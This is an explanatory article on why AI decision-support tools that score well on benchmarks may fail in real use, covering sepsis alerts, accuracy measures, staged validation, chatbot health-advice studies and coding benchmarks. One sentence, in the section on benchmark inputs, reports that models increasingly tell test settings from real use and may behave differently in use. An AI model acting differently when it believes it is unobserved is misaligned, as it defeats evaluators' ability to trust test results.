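# Testing whether AI-supported decisions hold up where they are used

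## What has to be true for an AI-supported decision to work in practice?

An AI-supported decision is one that a person makes with a prediction or recommendation from a model. For example, a nurse gets an alert that a patient may be getting worse, or a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Lenders, schools and software teams use similar tools.

Developers usually test decision-support models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. But the people who rely on a model need to know whether patients or defendants end up better off once it is running. That depends partly on the setting of use, meaning the people, data, equipment, workflow and time pressure surrounding whoever acts on the output. A model can score very well on a benchmark and still make no difference in that setting, or do harm.

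### From data to outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the path from data to outcome into steps and gives each a letter. A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the steps fit together.

The hospital's computers hold data about a patient, X: heart rate, temperature, blood results and medical history. The model turns X into a risk score, R(X), here the estimated probability that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. Software compares the score with a threshold and pages a nurse if the score is higher. Raji and colleagues call this sorting step the assessment. The nurse reads the page and calls a doctor, who makes a decision, D: start antibiotics, order more tests, or leave things as they are. The outcome, Y, is whether this patient survives. The hospital's policy, Z, determines which wards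 get the alert, who receives it and what they should do about it.

Any of these steps can fail while the rest work. If a blood result reaches the record three hours after the nurse drew the sample, the alert comes too late, even though the model works as well as before, the staff would have responded and the antibiotics would have helped. If the data arrive on time but the model scores the patient wrongly, an attentive, well-trained team acts on bad information. If the score is right but the alert threshold is too high, no page goes out.

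The decision also depends on how the person who reads the alert responds. A nurse whose last nine alerts were false may ignore the tenth, even if it is real. Raji and colleagues describe this alert fatigue as a particular danger where staff are already at capacity, and add that a visibly inaccurate model can lose so much trust that people dismiss its output altogether. The layout of the output can also affect their response. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a hiring tool that influences reviewers partly through which applications it lists first. A ward screen sorted by risk could steer attention in the same way.

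A nurse may also read the alert correctly and see nothing change, because the doctor has already started antibiotics or intensive care has no free bed. Rejecting an alert is sometimes the right decision. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) points out that clinicians may turn down advice because of a patient's wishes, another illness or information that the model lacks. A count of overrides therefore means little unless someone also records the reasons. Even when everything up to the decision goes right, the patient can die because the treatment does not help at that stage of the illness.

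### Three meanings of "it works"

People who say an AI system works may mean that the model is accurate, that people decide better with it, or that outcomes improve. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that the sepsis model is accurate, an analyst compares its scores with what happened to patients, and old records may be enough. Showing that doctors decide better with the alert requires comparing decisions made with and without it, and some standard for what a better decision is. Showing that the alert saves lives requires comparing deaths with and without it. Hospitals often settle for a proxy outcome, a quick or easy measure that stands in for the result people care about, such as minutes until the first dose of antibiotics. This is reasonable to measure, but a shorter wait is evidence about care and doesn't establish whether fewer patients die.

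None of the claims guarantees the next. An accurate alert is useless to a doctor who already knew what it reports. Doctors might treat the right patients sooner and save nobody if the treatment makes little difference. Conversely, a mediocre alert might improve survival just by sending nurses to the bedside more often. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) similarly note that measuring the accuracy of an HIV blood test is different from finding out whether testing blood reduces infections.

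### Measuring accuracy

For an alert that either fires or stays silent, five terms cover most of what a reader needs.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.
- AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
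- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a score of 30%, about 30 in 100 should turn out to have sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. Positive predictive value starts from the alert, which is what the nurse actually has. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more clinically relevant for that reason. It also depends heavily on how common the condition is:

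PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients in a setting where 20% have sepsis, and then on another 1,000 in a setting where 2% do.

| | 20% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 980 |
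| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260, about 69% | 18 / 116, about 16% |

Both columns describe the same model. The left column could be a test set for which the developers gathered many sick patients. The right column is closer to an ordinary ward, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate of serious deterioration among general inpatients at about 2% per patient per day. At that rate, staff would answer roughly 12 alerts a day for every 100 patients and check more than six patients for each real case. With sensitivity at 99% and prevalence at 2%, a fall in specificity of only three percentage points, from 99% to 96%, halves the positive predictive value from about two thirds to one third.

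The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. Textbooks usually do this, but *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that in practice sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the population. For instance, patients on a general ward may be at an earlier stage of sepsis than those in intensive care, and so harder to identify.

Researchers disagree about whether AUC misleads people about rare conditions. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it does, and give an example with two made-up scores. The first has an AUC of 0.93, but at a workable threshold only 11% of its alerts are correct, and staff face 16 calls a day per 100 patients. The second has an AUC of 0.88 and catches somewhat fewer cases (70% against 85%), but 30% of its alerts are correct and it produces fewer than half as many calls. A hospital that chose by AUC would pick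 the more burdensome alert. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUC properly measures ranking and was never meant to measure workload or cost, but they agree that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful". The disagreement is mostly about how people use AUC, and the two papers hold similar views on that.

AUC also does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. A patient at 90% risk would then be given a risk of 0.9%, and a doctor who took that figure at face value would probably send them home.

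Even a well-calibrated model needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk is in effect accepting up to nine false alarms for each real case. To calculate what they call net benefit, Van Calster and colleagues weight each false alert by its harm relative to the benefit of a correct one, subtract the weighted total from the number of correct alerts, and divide by the number of patients. In the 2% column there are 98 false alerts for 18 correct ones, or about 5.4 to one. If a ward would accept nine to one, net benefit is (18 − 98/9) / 1,000, which is slightly positive. If it would accept only four to one, net benefit is (18 − 98/4) / 1,000, which is negative, and the ward would do better with no alert. The weights depend on a belief about how much early treatment helps a real case, and comparing predictions with records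 can't show that.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose an alert has just fired for a patient. Y(1) is what will happen if the doctor starts antibiotics now, and Y(0) is what will happen if the doctor waits. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a case under a given choice, whether or not anyone makes that choice. The effect of early treatment on this patient is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

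The hospital can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. If the doctor treats, the hospital records Y(1), the outcome with treatment. Y(0), the outcome without treatment, never occurs, so more data would not reveal it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They can instead estimate an average effect by comparing groups of patients who are alike except for whether they were treated. Random assignment is the most dependable way to get such groups.

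The notation also shows why a high risk score is a poor guide to who will benefit. Suppose one patient would die without early treatment but live with it, and another would die either way. A perfect forecast of Y(0) would flag both, but treatment would help only the first. Raji and colleagues therefore distinguish ranking people by their risk if nobody intervenes from ranking them by how much the intervention would help. In their example, a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry. A forecast is not enough when the effect of acting is uncertain, as it often is in medicine. They see some merit in ranking by risk, since risk is easier to estimate and many people believe the worst-off should come first. But they object that organisations tend to make this choice by default when they adopt an existing tool.

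Another problem, explained in *From algorithms to action*, is that a model trained on past records predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they always have. Its score is a blend of Y(0) and Y(1), weighted by how often doctors treated similar patients in the past.

The same reasoning applies to the alert, with "shown" and "hidden" in place of "treat" and "wait". Raji and colleagues argue that a prediction can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions, so the alert can help only patients whose care it changes. Some invented figures illustrate how few patients that may be. In the 2% column, the alert flags 18 of 20 septic patients, but doctors were already treating 12 of them. Staff act on four of the other six alerts, and earlier treatment saves one patient in four. That is one life saved per 1,000 patients, leaving aside any harm from the 98 false alerts. Raising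 sensitivity from 90% to 95% would flag one more septic patient per 1,000 and, at the same rates, save about one more life per 18,000. Getting staff to act on all six alerts would save one more per 2,000. In this example, improving the staff's response saves many more lives than improving the model, though with other figures the order could reverse.

### Which check supports which claim

An accuracy figure describes how a model performed on the data used to measure it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use, such as a change in the mix of patients, how staff record information, or the link between symptoms and disease. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) write in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that even small shifts can significantly alter clinical performance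 and expose patients to harm.

Sometimes the way a team collects its test data makes the people in the test differ from the people the model will be used on. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Developers can confirm the diagnosis only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, a much more expensive scan. The positive predictive value among those patients may not hold for everyone who has an electrocardiogram, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups.

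Teams therefore test a model in stages, each closer to real use than the last.

| Check | What happens | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Developers score the model on a fixed set of tasks | The model can do this task on these cases |
| Local validation | Analysts run it on past records from the site that will use it | It would have been accurate on this site's past cases |
| Silent trial | It runs on live data while the site hides its output from those who decide | It is accurate on current cases, and its inputs and outputs arrive in time |
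| Field trial | People make real decisions with and without it, usually by random assignment | Showing the output changes decisions or outcomes here |
| Monitoring | The site keeps measuring inputs, accuracy, use and results after release | Conditions and performance remain close to those in the earlier checks |

The order depends partly on cost and risk. Randomised trials are expensive, so Joshi and colleagues want developers to find the obvious obstacles first, starting with a simple comparison of the patients in the training data with those on the ward. Vasey and colleagues recommend a small live evaluation between the silent trial and a large field trial. In this evaluation, which has a similar purpose to the early phases of a drug trial, researchers check safety and watch how people use the system.

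A silent trial provides no evidence about decisions, because nobody acts on the output. It may look like a test of benefit because it uses live patients and may run for months, but *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against inferring benefit from such a study merely because it is "prospective". With monitoring, a hospital that has no comparison group cannot tell how much an alert contributed to a fall in death rates after release, because the fall may have other causes.

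A field trial can support the strongest claim in the table, but if it records only whether patients did better, the hospital learns little beyond whether to keep the alert. Raji and colleagues recommend measuring separately how the system changes decisions and how those decisions change outcomes. That requires records linking scores, decisions and outcomes, which organisations often lack. They note that New York City publishes a great deal about how it evaluated its pretrial risk tool, but not how release decisions vary with the score. A hospital that stores the score, the time of the alert, the response and the outcome for every patient can tell whether staff ignored the alert or the treatment failed. If staff ignored it, the hospital needs to change the threshold or the workflow, whereas a more accurate model will not help if the treatment failed.

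## When does a benchmark score fail to predict performance in use?

A benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a model will do once a patient, a programmer or a call-centre manager relies on it, for four reasons. Real inputs may differ from the test inputs. A person may decide what to do with the model's answer. The people who receive the work may judge it by a different standard from the benchmark's. And even an accurate score may not be enough to settle the decision that someone wants to base on it.

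Much of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do very well on exams, and in a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year.

### Test inputs are tidier than real ones

An exam question about a sick patient supplies the age, symptoms, history and test results because someone with medical training has already worked out what matters, but patients don't write that way. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one, the patient reports vomiting, guesses that it's food poisoning, and only later mentions insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped injection and odd breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency.

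The researchers ran these cases in July 2026 on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. No model asked about long-term illness or medication in its reply to the first vomiting message. When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave such early advice, but still only one of the three models asked about illness or medication. The models did better on the chest-pain case, where all three opened with emergency warnings, so the weakness appears mostly when the first message sounds harmless.

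This is a small demonstration using cases the team picked to illustrate the problem. Early advice is not always unsafe. Once a patient stated a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases without special instruction. The study shows that exam questions skip a stage of the consultation, but it does not measure how often real patients come to harm at that stage.

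Test inputs can also be too familiar, because a model may have seen public test material in training but not a firm's private code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from public open-source projects. A model is given a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and hidden automated tests score the change it writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original human fix, or specific details of the problem text, for some of the tasks. Those tasks had evidently been in the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that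 mention it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. A model may then behave differently in use even if the task is the same.

### What happens when a person does the asking

Even when all the facts are available, someone has to give them to the model and then use its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much accuracy remains after these steps in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults.

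Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Participants then played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers counted a participant's conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

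The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all language models from 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

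| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and in about 69% of conversations. Participants named one about half as often as the models did in conversation. These rates are not strict stages of one process, because a participant could name a condition that the chatbot never mentioned. Still, they suggest two separate losses, one between the models working alone and the conversations, and another between the conversations and the participants' answers.

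Part of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. The model also made errors of its own. In one conversation, it recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another case, two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, so the missing fact may explain some of the difference.

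The second loss came after the model had replied. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking from the chatbot's list.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a condition correctly. If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The paper's abstract understates this difference by describing chatbot users only as "no better" than the control group.

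The gap was much smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, and the control group did not differ significantly from the users. What people do about their symptoms probably matters more for their health than whether they can name the cause. The comparison between 95% and 34% therefore overstates how much accuracy was lost on the more important question when people used the models.

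The results may also not apply to people with real symptoms, because participants were paid £2.25 to play a part and had no pain or fear. Someone who was ill might take more or less trouble over the conversation, and could answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. The scenarios also dealt with common conditions, for which a search engine works well, and Bean and colleagues note that rarer ones might give different results.

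### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the users' results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on each topic with how well its users did. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the benchmark scores and user success rates were largely uncorrelated.

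An exam score can fail to predict performance in use because exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, which the model only has to connect. They don't test whether it can identify a missing fact and ask for it, or help a lay reader choose between three plausible suggestions. Some of the weak correlation may also be noise, because a few topics had very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain).

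Conversations with simulated patients overestimated how well people did with the models. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models and told it to use lay language and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human participants. Their answers also varied far less than the participants' did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

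More importantly, the simulation did not show which scenarios people would struggle with. A scenario that scored ten points higher with simulated patients scored only two or three points higher with real ones on choosing a course of action. There was no relationship between simulated and real scores on naming conditions. The study did not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that copies of the same model read a scenario in much the same way, whereas real people differ in what they leave out.

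Research on simulated participants in psychology has found a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced an effect where the original study had found none. Developers can reasonably use simulated users to catch crude faults early, but they need to test with real users to estimate how well those users will do.

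### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now far out of date. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit. Repeating the experiment with current models would be the most direct way to find out. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and other kinds of users, and it is more encouraging.

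*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without specialist training who had access to several leading models during long sessions of computer-based biology work. They beat a control group without the models on 7 of 8 benchmarks, and beat experts on 3 of the 4 benchmarks that had expert scores. Untrained people can therefore gain a great deal from a chatbot, but these participants often did worse than the models did alone, so some accuracy is still lost when a person uses the model.

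Medical training may help people keep more of a model's benchmark performance when they use it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others got the diagnosis right. Bean's participants had trouble knowing which findings to report and telling a plausible suggestion from a poor one, and medical students can probably do both.

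Neither study followed real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failures did not fall significantly when trained clinicians in Kenya used a language model with their patients. On this evidence, Bean's result does not hold for every user or every model. It is still a good reason to test the person and the model together, because the size of the loss seems to depend on who is asking, what they are asking about and how long they spend.

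### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A benchmark may also leave out something that matters to the person who receives the output. In software, automated tests check whether a change behaves correctly in the situations they cover. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the code working.

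In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared whether code changes pass a benchmark's tests with whether maintainers would accept them. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's automated tests. METR counted any change that failed the tests as rejected. It checked this assumption on a small sample and found only one issue in 27 where a maintainer would accept a change that had failed the tests.

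Reviewers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own past decisions. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR used that rate as the baseline for good work and divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68.

Working back from METR's raw and adjusted gaps gives the average rates behind them. The AI changes passed the automated tests on about 57.6% of tasks, and maintainers would have accepted a change on about 22.7%. The calculation then goes:

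- Raw gap: 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 points
- Adjusted acceptance: 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4%
- Adjusted gap: 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points

So about 11 points of the raw gap reflect how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were with everybody. The remaining 24 are specific to the AI changes. Reviewers rejected some changes for style and quality, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests.

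The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human changes. With a sample that small, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from roughly 16 to 30 points. We can safely conclude that a gap exists, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size.

METR does not claim that the gap shows the models are incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR says that later ones might do differently. METR also found signs that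 acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but these largely vanished when it looked only at models that were the best of their time. It suggests that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed programmers down in its early 2025 trial.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its older models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If no model could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI found many more wrongful rejections than METR did because it looked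 only at tasks that models failed. A single benchmark can therefore overrate a model on some tasks and underrate it on others, and the overall percentage doesn't show which error is larger.

A model's score on a medical benchmark can depend heavily on what counts as success. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores a model on its diagnosis and also on whether it asked the necessary questions and took the required clinical steps. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met the full standard on the first attempt in only 29.4%. Across 31 models, the averages were 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for the full standard. Claude Opus 5 fell short mainly on the clinical steps, completing those that required its clinical tools in only 44.1% of cases, while it covered 89.9% of the questions it had to ask. A model described as "90% accurate" can therefore leave most of its cases unfinished,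 although the low scores do not show that patients would suffer, since some of the missed steps may rarely change the outcome.

### The "37% gap" for business agents

A widely repeated figure is that AI agents in business (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) show a 37% performance gap between laboratory benchmarks and real deployment. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a company blog post, gives this figure and presents it as a finding from an evaluation of six agents on 300 tasks.

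That evaluation, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), did not measure the gap. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks written for the purpose, not in a working business, and recorded cost, speed, accuracy, compliance with rules and consistency. Mehta takes the 37% from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues on getting several agents to work together. According to Mehta, that paper found success rates of 90% for well-coordinated groups of agents and 53% to 60% for single agents. The 37% may be the difference between 90% and 53%, though the match could be a coincidence. If it is that difference, the figure compares two system designs and does not measure the effect of deployment.

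Mehta's claim to predict "production success" also needs care, because the outcome was 15 specialists' ratings of how ready the agents seemed for deployment. A combined score correlated with those ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. These correlations reflect what the specialists looked for in an agent, and they reportedly valued reliability most.

Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail when it repeats the task. But Mehta's reliability figures are hard to follow. For one agent, the rate of eight successes in a row (72.8%) is higher than the rate of success on a single run (70.3%), which is impossible on the same tasks. The consistency test used a sample of 60 tasks, which might explain the discrepancy, but the paper describes the change as a drop. The gap between tests and use may well be large for business agents, but the 37% figure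 is not evidence of its size.

### Tests that make a model look worse

An artificial test format can also make a model score worse than it would perform in use. In a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies, a figure that received wide press coverage. They required the product to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

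Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the triage failure came from the test format. In a first experiment with their own cases, they held the details of an asthma attack fixed and changed only the form of the answer. Three of the five models picked the emergency option in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when answering in its own words. The other two models were right every time in both formats.

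An early version of the paper, which reported only this first experiment, concluded that natural conversation improves the models' performance. The team then repeated the test with the 60 original cases and six models, and the effect reversed. The table shows accuracy across all 60 cases and, for the four clear emergencies, the share of answers that were not urgent enough.

| How the case reads | How the model answers | Correct, all cases | Not urgent enough, emergencies |
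|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original exam wording | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Here the letter format made the models look better, largely because of how their free-text answers were scored. Every free-text answer counted as a failure on the emergencies was put in category C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to get seen that same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or they could not check it. A doctor who reviewed two such answers judged them appropriate and safe. Two of the six models under test did the scoring, and they had to reduce each conditional plan to a single letter.

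The 51.6% failure rate also comes from only four cases, each presented in 16 variants, and 28 of the 33 failures concerned asthma. The reviewing doctor did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not conclude that the models are safe, and their design would not support that conclusion. The models generated a new answer for each format, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. The researchers also tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health itself, and only one doctor reviewed the answers. The main limitation is that none of the formats let the patient reply. When the models answered in their own words, 37% of the answers asked at least one question, and a single-message test treats that opening question as the final advice. The researchers recommend scripting the patient's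 replies in advance so that a model can ask questions before it advises.

### When a simulated ranking holds up

Some simulations do predict results in other settings. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) built simulated bank call centres from old call records and asked language models to forecast the effects of changes such as adding evening staff or installing an AI voice agent. They then asked 12 models to forecast the effects of 33 real organisational changes from disguised descriptions. About half of these changes involved software teams adopting AI tools, and a third involved call centres.

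The models ranked in nearly the same order in both tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92. Ranking two models by their simulation results identified the better forecaster of real changes 89% of the time, compared with 67% for ranking them by price.

The correlation of 0.92 is less reliable than it appears. Its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92 and leaves out the uncertainty in the simulation scores. Excluding the two changes at a US bank, whose records also helped to validate the simulator, lowers the correlation to 0.73. The models' scores on the real changes were close together, so small differences could change the order of the models in the middle of the ranking. The researchers settled the final list of 33 changes only after the simulation results were available. Siddiqui works for Afterflow, which publishes the benchmark, and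 the simulator's code is private.

A solid correlation means the benchmark ranks models in roughly the right order, but their forecasts can still be far off. Every model predicted about five times as many repeat calls from a voice agent as the simulator did, and the simulator itself rests on assumptions about voice agents. Part of the agreement between the rankings also seems to reflect how well each model estimated its own uncertainty, since forecasts with sensible ranges score higher. No organisation carried out a model's recommended plan, so the study does not show whether following the advice would be worthwhile.

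This simulation carried over because the two tests in RehearsalBench involve the same kind of work. In both, a model reads a description, writes a forecast and receives a score under similar rules, with no person in between. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did not carry over because they replaced real people, who mattered most to the result. A benchmark can be a good guide to which model to try first even if it reveals little about how well people will do with it.

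### Does the score settle the decision?

Someone who buys or installs a system has to act, and a score is useful to them only as far as it separates the cases for acting from the cases against. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a formal test. Let E(s) be everything that the benchmark records about a candidate system s, and let D(s) be the right action, such as "install" or "reject". The benchmark settles the decision if there is some rule φ for which

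D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s.

A benchmark records enough to guide a decision only if two candidates with the same recorded evidence never call for different actions. A single exception shows that something is missing. Suppose two sepsis alerts have the same AUC, sensitivity and specificity, but one pages the nurse within two minutes and the other after three hours. A hospital should install only the first, but if the benchmark did not record the delay, no rule based on its results could tell them apart.

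More elaborate statistics cannot distinguish two candidates with identical evidence E, because any ranking, calibration curve or confidence interval calculated from the same results is a function of E. Distinguishing them requires new information, either from another measurement or from a justified assumption. Bean's results hint at how this could matter in practice. Command R+ had the lowest score when the models worked alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

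Mansouri and Arai's worked examples come from chemistry and materials science, where the missing measurement is available to check decisions against. In one, they used a chemical's results on seven laboratory tests to decide its likely result on an eighth, which detects a type of stress in cells. They grouped chemicals with identical results on the first seven. In 97.9% of the groups, some chemicals were positive on the eighth test and others negative.

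A group counts as mixed if it contains even one exception, so decisions based on mixed groups can still have a low error rate. When the researchers used the majority answer for each group, they were wrong about only 1.19% of chemicals. Running the eighth test on nearly all of the chemicals cut the errors to 0.027%. The extra testing is worth paying for only if one test costs less than about 1.2% of the cost of one wrong decision. In a second example, which used predictions of a material's stability to make decisions about its electrical properties, the majority answer was wrong 20.3% of the time, so an extra measurement was worth up to about a fifth of the cost of a wrong decision.

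Almost no benchmark would pass the strict test for a decision about people, and buyers accept some risk of error anyway, so the test is most useful for showing what a benchmark leaves out. The cost comparison is more practical. A hospital choosing between the two sepsis alerts can weigh the cost of timing them on its own wards against the harm of installing one that pages too late.

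## How can a model be checked on site before anyone acts on its output?

A hospital can test a sepsis alert before any nurse receives one. Local validation shows how the alert would have performed on the hospital's past patients, and if the results are good enough, a silent trial can test it on current ones. Nobody acts on the output during either check, so neither can lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

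To validate a sepsis model locally, analysts first have to decide which patients to include, what counts as sepsis, which of a patient's many scores to use, where to set the threshold and how to count the alerts. Each decision can change the result a great deal, as hospitals have found with the Epic Sepsis Model since its release in 2018.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. It built its sepsis model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of at least 0.76. The University of Michigan's hospital had licensed the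 model, but no one outside Epic had independently checked that figure.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did so. They examined 38,455 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the septic ones. The other accuracy figures follow from these:

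- Septic patients flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Sensitivity: 843 / 2,552, about 33%
- Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971, about 12%

Staff would therefore have checked about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.
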